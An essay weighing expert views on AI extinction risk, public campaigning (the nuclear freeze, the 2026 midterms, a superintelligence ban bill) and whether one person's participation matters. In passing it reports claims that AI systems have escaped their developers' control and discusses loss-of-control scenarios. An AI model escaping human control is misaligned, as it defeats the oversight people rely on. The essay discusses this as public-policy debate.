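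Experts who study the dangers disagree about which matter most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 of them each chose, from 24 areas of risk, the three that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8 percent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice.

Sceptics have some good evidence in the track record of AI predictions. The philosopher Michael Huemer, in *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?*, recalls that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took nearly forty years. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do.

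More recent mistakes have been underestimates of AI progress. In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* argued that progress had slowed, and that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reported in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" that public models usually matched or beat skilled humans on its coding and optimisation tasks. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given AI about a 2 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July, so their low estimate of extinction risk deserves somewhat less deference.

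But someone can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it will kill anyone. When the tournament's organisers checked the early results, the participants who had forecast best were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the rest. Nobody can build up a good record of predicting extinction either, because nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction. Huemer is right that people have often raised false alarms about the end of the world, but they would have the same record of failure whether or not the next danger was real.

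People who judge arguments about AI risk without relying on experts tend to believe whichever good speaker they heard last. But experts disagree, so a layperson who "trusts the experts" may simply be picking the one she likes. She can avoid both mistakes by starting from the whole range of informed opinion and weighting each side by her reasons for trusting it. She needn't defer to anybody about how much danger the benefits of AI are worth, because computer scientists know no more about that than other people do.

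### When the warnings come from the companies

Goldman's advice to consider people's interests is hard to follow here, because the people building AI are also issuing many of the warnings. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and prominent critic of the industry, sees a commercial strategy in these warnings. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says that executives market faulty systems as all-knowing and superpowerful while lobbying to regulate themselves, so that nobody holds them liable under existing law. The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he calls extinction a story that the industry itself has imposed.

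It is reasonable to suspect AI companies of exaggerating the risk for their own gain. Investors may want a share in anything powerful enough to end the world, and strict rules for dangerous systems can keep out smaller competitors. But companies have usually gained more by playing risks down. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites the tobacco and energy industries as examples. Commercial motives also explain executives' warnings better than those of Jacob Coxon, who gave up his job, or Evan Hubinger, who said publicly that his employer had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Both seem sincere but could still be wrong, and people who work for years among colleagues with the same fear may stop hearing good objections to it.

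Many of the sceptics have interests too. LeCun spent years at Meta, which was building AI. Brookings discloses that Meta is a donor, though it says donations don't influence its authors. Groups that campaign against AI depend on donations from people who are afraid of it. Ignoring everyone with a stake in the answer would leave few people to listen to.

It's more useful to ask what each person is in a position to know. Marcus (2026) does this in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* with Coxon, who spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's claims, thinks the extinction scenario is absurd, but he defends Coxon against people who were smearing him. Coxon can testify to what people at those companies commonly think, but his work on language models didn't teach him whether humanity will exist in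 five years. Similarly, employees are the best witnesses to what a company is building and how carefully, while outside evaluators are better judges of what the product can do. A biologist is the person to ask whether it could help someone make a pathogen, but nobody has experience of how a superintelligence would behave.

### Eighty percent on the sceptics

Suppose a woman weighs all this and sides with the sceptics. She thinks there is an 80 percent chance that they are right and that the risk over the next ten years is practically zero. She gives the other 20 percent to people who, like Hubinger, put it at 10 percent. Her own estimate should then be:

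(0.8 × 0%) + (0.2 × 10%) = 2%

She thinks the sceptics are probably right, but her estimate of the risk is still 2 percent. To get it below 0.1 percent, she would have to be more than 99 percent sure that they are right, which is a lot of confidence to place in one side of a dispute she can't judge for herself.

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thinks people who dismiss the risk often miss this point. The burden of proof therefore falls more heavily on those who say there is nothing to worry about. He recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed after the *Challenger* disaster put it at about 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles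 in 135 flights. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, which Price offers as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that threatens the species. Someone who took a flight every day for ten years would have about a 0.04 percent chance of being in such an accident, roughly a fiftieth of the woman's 2 percent.

A 2 percent risk is also familiar. American fire departments respond to about a third of a million home fires a year, among some 130 million households, so a household has a 2 to 3 percent chance of a fire over ten years. People install smoke alarms, buy insurance, and then mostly think about other things.

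One objection is that this reasoning lets anyone with a frightening enough story make demands on everyone else. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, raises it by comparing the argument to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. The essay argues that calling a harm infinite ends reasoned debate, because its probability then stops mattering. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, and the woman's calculation contains no infinities. But it does depend heavily on her 20 percent. She needs a reason for that figure, such as the standing of the people who are worried, because an equally confident prediction from a street preacher would not justify it.

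The result also depends on the method of averaging. Some forecasters prefer the geometric average of the odds, which gives more influence to forecasts near 0 or 100 percent. With the same weights, and LeCun's 0.01 percent in place of zero, that method gives about 0.04 percent, a fiftieth of the simple average. It suits a group of forecasters who each hold a different piece of the evidence. But the woman is asking which of two camps has understood the situation, and the simple average is correct for that question because she faces the full 10 percent if the worried camp is right. Still, the gap between the two results is a good reason not to treat her 2 percent as a measurement.

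### What an hour at Harvard changed

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public book talk at Harvard. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave to the same anonymous questions before and after the event.

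They asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved only from "40–60%" to the next one up. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Newcomers changed their answers most. Nine of the fifteen who had previously heard only a little about the arguments raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

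The talk persuaded some people, but that doesn't show they became better informed. Kestin and Soares didn't test what anyone had learned, and since nobody knows the true probability, a higher estimate isn't necessarily more accurate. They also had no comparison group that heard a sceptic, who might have lowered the newcomers' estimates by just as much. Newcomers and well-read people gave similar estimates before the talk, but the newcomers' were higher by the end. If the talk had only taught newcomers what the well-read people already knew, the newcomers' estimates would have had no reason to end up higher. In about an hour, the newcomers also gained the most confidence.

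Kestin and Soares read the extra confidence as a sign of greater clarity. They also acknowledge that the audience chose to attend and may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Even before the talk, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Soares campaigns on the issue, was the speaker, and co-wrote both the book and the study. Someone else should therefore repeat the exercise, with a quiz and with sceptics giving half the talks, though his involvement is no reason to doubt the figures.

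### The case that extinction gets too much attention

Some critics think extinction would get too much attention even if everyone who warned of it were honest and disinterested. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) think dangers can have charisma, as endangered animals do. People care a great deal about the Siberian tiger and very little about the sandy blind mole-rat, whatever the biosphere needs. Superintelligence has plenty of charisma because of Skynet, the computer that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. Climate change has less because it mostly looks like bad weather.

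Agar and Vilaça distinguish worrying more about a danger because of new evidence from worrying more for any other reason, such as a good film. The television series *The Last of Us* made many people think about a fungus that destroys civilisation, but gave them no evidence that it could happen. A scientific paper documenting such infections in mice would have been evidence. Agar and Vilaça accept that ChatGPT was real evidence for worrying a bit more about AI, but suspect that much of the rest of the worry comes from Skynet. They fear that, because people can only worry so much, worrying about Skynet leaves too little concern for climate change and the next pandemic.

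This distinction is worth keeping, and any reader can apply it to the next alarming headline. The paper's conclusion is harder to accept. The paper openly does not assess how likely an unfriendly superintelligence is, and without that assessment nobody can tell whether people worry about it too much. A risk's charisma can also make people worry too little, because a danger that sounds like a film plot is easy to dismiss.

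Other critics care most about the harm AI does now. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that exaggerating AI's abilities has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready. The Scientific American essay *AI Is an Existential Threat* (2023) warns that people who let algorithms make decisions about hiring, loans and even what to watch may gradually get worse at judging for themselves. It argues that visions of catastrophe obscure this kind of harm.

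Richards and three colleagues, one of whom is a vice president at Google, give the fullest version of the argument that extinction is a distraction. Governments pass only so many laws a year and researchers have limited time, so making extinction a global priority must take something away from work on surveillance, disinformation and workers' livelihoods. People already accept this reasoning about asteroids, which could certainly end civilisation but get little money. Remedies for extinction risk can also conflict with remedies for other harms. A ban on publishing powerful models might keep them from running out of control, but it would also make them harder to inspect and help a few companies dominate the market. Richards and colleagues consider the risk remote but not zero, and they support some research on it. They think it is remote because AI depends on people for electricity, chips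 and repairs, and people would have many chances to intervene before machines could run a whole economy.

Huemer is less alarmed because he thinks AI is unlikely to exterminate humanity. He argues that doing so would take a long and intricate plan, which a machine is very unlikely to carry out by accident unless it literally has desires, and he sees no reason to think that computers doing arithmetic have any. If people did learn to build a machine with desires, he thinks they would probably give it kind ones. He also points out that humans are far more intelligent than ants but haven't tried to exterminate them. Intelligence doesn't guarantee victory either, he argues, since a genius locked in a cell can't get out just by being smarter than the guard. He says the world chess champion would beat the best program every time if the program had to start without a knight. He thinks advanced AI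 is more likely to save humanity from an asteroid or a pandemic than to destroy it.

A chess program pursues checkmate through long, intricate plans whether or not it wants anything, and humans have wiped out many species unintentionally by taking the land they lived on. The stronger point is the example of chess at a handicap. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon played six fairly fast games against the program Komodo, which started each without a knight, and he won the match 5–1. But the comparison helps only if people start with an advantage that large over AI. Huemer is right to ask how big that advantage will be, whether people will keep it, and what the world would lose by delaying a technology that might cure diseases.

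### Does one worry push out another?

Whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms is partly a factual question, and Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

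The items about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people less concerned about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which participants still rated as more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result was of borderline statistical significance. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

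Studies of other dangers suggest the same. Agar and Vilaça took the idea of a "finite pool of worry" from the psychologist Elke Weber, and the COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test it. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) questioned the same 1,858 people in the UK in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Their concern about climate change had hardly changed, although the share of British tweets that mentioned the climate had more than halved. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023), a larger study in the United States, Italy and China that Weber worked on, found that people paid less attention to climate change as the pandemic took hold, but did not worry about it less.

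Some people may even worry more about one danger because of another. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. Of those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56 percent were highly worried about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44 percent of those whom the war had affected least. But the difference may arise because anxious people give higher answers to both questions. The paper also cites research that supports Weber's original idea, including studies in which concern about the climate fell during recessions, so the question remains unsettled.

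In these studies, caring about extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about a neighbour who loses her job to AI. But attention is limited, and Richards and colleagues' distraction argument was chiefly about legislators and researchers, whom none of the studies examined. Swoboda and colleagues looked at what politicians had done and found little sign of distraction. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that some measures compete, since removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so a sceptic may want a second opinion. People don't have to choose between reducing present harms and preventing extinction when a single measure does both, such as letting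 outsiders inspect powerful systems.

### How much is enough

Someone who doesn't work on AI knows enough about the risk if she can do the following:

- explain how AI might cause a catastrophe through loss of control and through misuse, and give a good reason to doubt each account
- say roughly how far apart the informed estimates are, over what period, and why nobody can measure the risk
- give her own rough estimate, and say what would raise or lower it
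- name the main things that governments and companies could do about it, and who would decide
- say which present harms of AI also deserve her attention.

An ordinary person can check her understanding by trying to describe the view she rejects in words its supporters would accept. Learning this much requires no mathematics or subscriptions, and a few evenings should be enough. An engineer considering a job at an AI company or anyone planning to lobby a legislator needs to know much more, because other people will rely on what they say.

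After that, more information is useful only if it could change something she does. Suppose the bus driver, who puts the risk at about 3 percent, would write to her congressman at anything above half a percent, but wouldn't change her job or her savings unless it passed 20. An article that moved her estimate to 2 or 5 percent would change none of these decisions. Most AI news is like this, whether it reports a slightly better model or a famous person's latest percentage. She would have reason to reconsider if outside evaluators reported that a system in ordinary use had escaped its operators' control, or if researchers found a reliable way to check what goals a system has. She would probably hear news like that without searching for it. She would also have something new to read about if Congress were about to vote on AI.

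The student has passed this point. After five weeks of reading forecasts, he can explain both sides better than most journalists, and his estimate is still 10 percent. Before he opens the next article, he could ask himself what he might learn from it that would change what he does tomorrow.

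## Whether public pressure works, and what one person adds

The bus driver's letter to her congressman could be a waste of twenty minutes for two reasons. Governments and companies might ignore the public on AI, in which case nobody's letter matters. Or they might respond to public pressure, but only to so much of it that one more letter makes no difference.

### What the nuclear freeze movement achieved

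The campaigners who called the October walkout against AI cite the campaign for a nuclear freeze as a precedent. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* says that experts called a freeze naive, that a million people filled Central Park on 12 June 1982, and that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink."

The freeze began with a proposal that Randall Forsberg, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote in 1980. She wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons simultaneously, in a way that each could verify. The idea was simple enough for town meetings to vote on, and many did. The Central Park rally drew an estimated crowd of about half a million to a million, and was one of the largest political demonstrations in American history. In polls, around 70 percent of Americans favoured a freeze. Ten states held referendums on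 it in the autumn of 1982, and it passed in nine.

The campaigners never got their freeze. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149, but voted money for the MX missile later the same month. The Senate rejected the resolution. In 1984 Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, lost 49 states to Ronald Reagan. Tensions between the superpowers did not ease after the march either. In November 1983, seventeen months later, new American missiles began arriving in Europe, Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks, and a NATO exercise alarmed Soviet leaders enough that they put some of their forces on alert. The treaty that abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles came in December 1987, after the freeze campaign had largely faded.

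Historians disagree about how much credit the movement deserves for that treaty. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the campaigns against the bomb, gives it a great deal. Reagan had opposed nearly every arms control treaty his predecessors signed before he took office, and he began to propose cuts as protests grew in America and Europe. Robert McFarlane, one of his national security advisers, later said the White House had taken the freeze seriously as a threat to its weapons programme and possibly to Reagan's re-election. Jeffrey Knopf (1998) likewise concluded that protest helped get the administration to negotiate.

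Paul Lettow (2005) gives more of the credit to Reagan, arguing that he had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before the marches and always meant to negotiate once he had rearmed. Others credit Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985 and wanted to spend less on weapons. But Matthew Evangelista (1999) traced some of Gorbachev's policies to Soviet scientists who had been working with Western scientists and activists, so the movement had some influence under this explanation too.

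The movement probably brought arms talks forward by making them more attractive to a president who already had some wish for them. That is a real achievement, though nobody can say by how many months it did so or how much it reduced the chance of war. People who campaign for an AI freeze might also get something other than what they asked for, several years later. That would be a long wait if Hubinger is right that catastrophe could come within a decade.

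A single historical case can't show what would have happened without the protests, but researchers can sometimes estimate this using differences in the weather. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States. Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013) compared places where it rained that day with similar places where it stayed dry. Rain kept people at home but was unrelated to local politics, so later differences between the places probably came from the rallies. Where it stayed dry, Republicans did better in the 2010 elections and members of Congress voted more conservatively. Madestam and colleagues estimated that each additional protester brought Republicans 7 to 14 votes, perhaps because people who met at a rally went on to organise. But the Tea Party was pushing one of the two main parties in a direction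 it already leaned, an advantage AI campaigners don't have.

### What concern about AI had changed by December 2026

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed the most drastic measure, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency has written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The United States would also seek agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere else.

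The outcry over Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic did not prompt the bill. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, is dated 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, and cites earlier incidents in which AI systems had escaped their developers' control. On the same day, according to Common Dreams, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced a far milder bill that would give companies voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely.

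When Sanders and Casar unveiled their legislation on 23 September, some employees of AI companies endorsed it, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The bill was unlikely to pass a Congress that had failed to agree on much weaker rules. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to start again.

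The actions of governors are better evidence that politicians were responding to the September warnings. Gavin Newsom of California signed an order on 18 September to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI four days later. Cappelletti describes potential presidential candidates rushing to show they took the issue seriously. They presumably thought voters cared, or soon would.

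The companies changed what they said. Dario Amodei called for a joint slowdown four days after the resignation, and two days later Sam Altman warned that humanity could lose control of the future to AI. The timing suggests that pressure had some effect, but much of it came from the companies' own employees, and both men had talked about catastrophic risk for years. Such statements also require no sacrifice until a company holds back a model that its rivals would release. Sanders's Senate office points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all previously said they would pause or stop development if their safeguards fell short, and accuses them of taking no meaningful steps to honour those commitments.

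### The November midterms

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centres, the buildings that house AI computers, with helping Democrats in key races. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters went against the industry on 40 of the 41 local ballot measures on data centres.

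Very little of the opposition to data centres was about extinction. Opponents complained of noise, falling property values, water use and higher electricity bills, according to PBS News' *how data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. In the polls it cites, opposition rose from 49 percent early in the year to 61 percent in the summer, before the September warnings. A vote against a data centre may still slow AI a little if companies run short of places to build, but if they build in the next county instead, the vote moves the noise there without reducing the risk from AI.

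Campaigners against superintelligence would most like to claim Abdul El-Sayed's victory in Michigan's Senate race. He supported a ban and called AI the most important issue of the election (Curi, 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*), though he tied it to jobs and the cost of living. But *Abdul el Sayed defeats Mike Rogers in Michigan race* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes a contest over healthcare, the economy and foreign policy. Nationally, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, 2026, *AP Voter Poll*). Voters ranked AI eleventh of sixteen issues in a Pew poll cited in *国际观察丨美国中期选举* (黄, 2026).

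Campaign spending isn't clear evidence either. Political action committees linked to the AI debate spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats, some seeking light regulation and others stronger safeguards. In New York, the light-regulation side spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and the other side spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Most Republicans whom either side supported in close races lost in November, but Democrats did well everywhere. Curi adds that these groups' advertisements had mostly avoided the subject of AI, so voters could hardly have been judging it.

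By December 2026, concern about AI had given politicians a reason to talk about superintelligence, and a few of them a reason to promise a ban, but no ban had become law.

### The case against involving the public

Some people who take the risk seriously still prefer a quiet debate among specialists, because public campaigns need simple demands. Critics of the nuclear freeze said it would lock in Soviet advantages and prevent the replacement of old weapons with safer ones. The Sanders-Casar bill is open to a similar complaint. According to its summary, it covers any system that can match humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or could easily be modified to do so, which is much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that its president said might already count as artificial general intelligence, according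 to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A court might therefore conclude that the ban covered products already on sale.

Supporters can answer that legislators narrow definitions before a bill becomes law, and that public pressure only has to get them to start. Not all of the public's demands are crude. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, which many specialists also favour. A pause that applied only to American companies might give China the lead, but Sanders responds by citing Reagan's treaty with Gorbachev, and the freeze movement also wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop together.

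A popular demand can also do harm when it succeeds. German campaigners against nuclear power helped persuade their government to close reactors, and coal replaced much of the lost electricity. Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. The campaigners' worry about accidents was reasonable, but they gave too little thought to what would replace the reactors.

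Fear makes mistakes of this kind more likely, because frightened people want something done at once. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and only one senator voted against it. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, Eastman (2026) argues that people are deliberately stirring up this sort of panic about AI. Reagan similarly said in 1982 that foreign agents were helping to instigate the freeze. The FBI reported the next year that Soviet agents had tried to influence the movement but did not control it. Any large movement includes a few people with their own motives, but that doesn't show that its members are wrong. The Patriot Act is a better reason for caution, although so far Congress has erred towards doing too little about AI.

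Someone who believes that a few engineers are about to kill everyone may decide that violence is justified. In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after a report that a former member of the protest group Stop AI might harm employees. The group reaffirmed its commitment to non-violence. Violence is wrong, and it also tends to defeat its purpose. Omar Wasow (2020) studied black-led protests in the 1960s and found that peaceful ones won votes for the Democrats, then the party of civil rights, while violent ones probably drove enough white voters to the Republicans to decide the 1968 presidential election. Organisers can reduce the danger by giving frightened people something lawful to do, but a larger movement will contain more unstable people, and its leaders can't watch them all.

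Mobilisation might also turn AI safety into one party's cause. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. In mid-September, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

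Opinion on climate change followed this course. In the late 1990s Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to tell Gallup that global warming had begun, but by 2008 roughly three-quarters of Democrats and four in ten Republicans said so. Once people identify a belief with the other side, further evidence persuades them less. A partisan movement would also have trouble passing laws soon. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to reach the two-thirds of both chambers required to override him.

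The polls give some reason for hope, because the gap has opened without conservatives becoming less concerned. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) found early in the year that 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Sanders attended a conference on the subject alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The bus driver could help a little by choosing arguments her Republican neighbours would accept, and by not treating a question about AI as a question about Trump.

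These dangers aren't enough reason for the public to stay out, since AI companies will lobby in any case, and politicians who hear from nobody else will probably do what the companies want. But whether taking part does good depends on what people ask for, and on whether they would still want it if they thought about what would come next.

### The inefficacy objection

Suppose that a movement would do good. One person may still doubt that she has any reason to join it:

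1. A person has a reason to contribute to a collective effort, for the sake of its result, only if her contribution would make a difference to that result.
2. Whether governments restrain AI depends on so many people that her contribution would make no difference.
3. So she has no reason of this kind to contribute.

Philosophers call this the inefficacy objection and have mostly discussed it in connection with pollution and meat. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) asked whether it is wrong to take a gas-guzzling car for a Sunday drive just for fun. Rieder, in *Ethics in the Age of Catastrophe*, puts the emissions from such a drive at about 14 kilograms of carbon dioxide, whereas dangerous warming takes trillions of tonnes. Sinnott-Armstrong went through the moral principles that might forbid the drive and found that none clearly did. He thought people should instead work to get governments to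 act. But the objection seems to apply to that advice too, because the effect of one letter to a government is about as negligible as that of a single drive.

Derek Parfit rejected the first premise in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* (Kahn, 2023) describes a version of his best-known example, in which a thousand people each turn a dial that slightly increases the current through a victim. No single turn makes a perceptible difference to the victim's pain, but together the turns leave him in agony. If people act wrongly only when their own act makes things worse, none of the thousand has done anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Presumably an act can also be right because it belongs to a set that together does good.

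This answer has a problem when other people don't do their part. If a million letters would change the law but only three thousand people will ever write, the bus driver's letter would do good only as one of a million. Those million letters will never be written, so it's hard to see why the good they would do gives her a reason to spend her evening writing one.

Shelly Kagan (2011) accepted the first premise and attacked the second. Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most customers who buy a chicken make no difference, but one in every 25 triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know where she falls in the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to die, which averages out to one chicken. Kagan thought that all such cases work this way, even the one with the dials, because if a thousand turns take the victim from comfort to agony,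 at least one of them must have made him worse off.

Mark Budolfson (2019) replied that real supply chains have slack. Shops throw away unsold meat, wholesalers hold stock, and farmers respond only to large changes in demand. A customer may have good reason to think she is nowhere near the point where anyone would order more, so her expected effect can be far below one chicken. Politics has slack too. A senator's staff may tell him that calls heavily favour a bill, but not whether there were 4,000 or 4,001, and he may already have promised his vote to someone else.

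Julia Nefsky (2011, 2017) doubted that every case has a hidden trigger. Pain may be vague in the way baldness is, so that no single dial marks the change, just as no single hair does. Kahn calls cases without a trigger "insignificant difference cases" and acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether they exist. Nefsky argued that people can help to bring about a result even if it would have been the same without them. They can do so when the result is still open and might fail to come about partly because too few people contribute. A letter can help in this sense while Congress is undecided, but not after the vote.

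Nefsky explains why one person's contribution needn't be pointless, but not how much it matters. A mother who can either write to her senator or help her daughter with algebra wants to know how strong her reason to write is. If her daughter will certainly learn something and the letter will help only in Nefsky's sense, it isn't obvious why she should ever choose the letter. To weigh the two, she needs some estimate of what the letter might achieve.

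### Eight lives each

Suppose that a million people take part in a campaign, and that together they reduce the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, say from 10 percent to 9.9. There are about eight billion people alive, so the expected number of lives saved is:

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000

That comes to 8 lives for each of a million participants. A doctor might be pleased to save that many in a year, and the participant may have given up only a few Saturdays. The figure would be far larger if the calculation included future generations.

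But 8 is an average, and the bus driver needs to know the marginal effect, which is how much the result would change if she joined rather than stayed at home. Parfit showed how much the two can differ. A hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise them to safety. If four volunteers have already come and a fifth joins them, each can claim an equal share of the hundred rescues, which is 20 lives, but the fifth has added nothing. She should leave if she can save ten people elsewhere. If only three volunteers have come and nobody else can, her share as the fourth would be 25 lives, but all hundred miners depend on her.

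The marginal effect of joining a campaign depends on how the campaign's total effect grows with the number of participants. If the total is proportional to that number, the millionth person adds the average effect per person, which is 8. If it grows with the square root of the number, because the first few thousand people attract most of the attention, the millionth person adds half the average, or 4. If it grows with the square, because people recruit and encourage each other, the millionth person adds twice the average, or 16. In general, if the total effect is proportional to *n* raised to the power *a*, where *n* is the number of participants, the marginal effect is about *a* times the average.

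A threshold can change the calculation far more. Suppose that Congress will act only if at least a million people take part. The bus driver then changes the outcome only if exactly 999,999 others take part. If her estimate of how many will do so is a bell curve centered on a million, with a standard deviation of 100,000, the chance of this is about 1 in 250,000. Her expected contribution is 8 million lives divided by 250,000, or 32 lives, which is four times the average. If she expects only half a million people, with the same uncertainty, the chance is so small that her expected contribution falls to about one ten-thousandth of a life.

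Nobody can forecast turnout that precisely, and Congress has no single threshold. Each legislator starts to worry about an issue at a different point, and few of them know where theirs is. A person who has no idea where these thresholds lie therefore has close to the average chance of making a difference. Often, though, she will have some idea. Her call is more likely to matter to a state legislator who has heard from six people about a bill than to a famous senator who has heard from sixty thousand. In an experiment by Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015), phone calls from constituents to randomly chosen Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill raised the chance of a legislator supporting it by about 12 percentage points. Most votes on AI will involve richer opponents than that one did.

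Participants also contribute very unequally. Forsberg wrote the proposal that the freeze movement adopted, while most of the people in Central Park only attended the rally. If a few hundred organisers account for half of a campaign's effect, the average for everyone else falls from 8 lives to 4.

### If the assumptions are wrong

The figure of 0.1 percentage points was invented to make the arithmetic easy, but someone who accepts Yann LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01 percent can't think a campaign would cut the risk by that much. A fairer assumption is that a campaign of a million people removes 1 percent of whatever risk there is. The table shows each person's average share on that assumption, and again if the campaign is 100,000 times less effective. For scale, it also shows the cost of saving as many lives through a very good malaria charity, at about $5,000 a life.

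| Estimated chance of extinction | Expected lives saved per person | Cost of doing the same good through a malaria charity | Cost if the campaign is 100,000 times less effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent (Hubinger) | 8 | $40,000 | 40 cents |
| 2 percent | 1.6 | $8,000 | 8 cents |
| 0.38 percent (superforecasters) | 0.3 | $1,500 | 1.5 cents |
| 0.01 percent (LeCun's upper limit) | 0.008 | $40 | 0.04 cents |

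The table mixes estimates over different periods, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But the campaign's effectiveness matters more than the dispute between LeCun and Hubinger, because moving from the top row to the bottom divides the result by a thousand, while moving to the last column divides it by 100,000. Someone who accepts the sceptics' estimate may therefore have a good reason to join an effective campaign, while someone who is terrified may have almost no reason to join a useless one. A factor of 100,000 isn't absurdly pessimistic, because it would mean that a million people together removed one ten-millionth of the risk, and many petitions probably achieve less.

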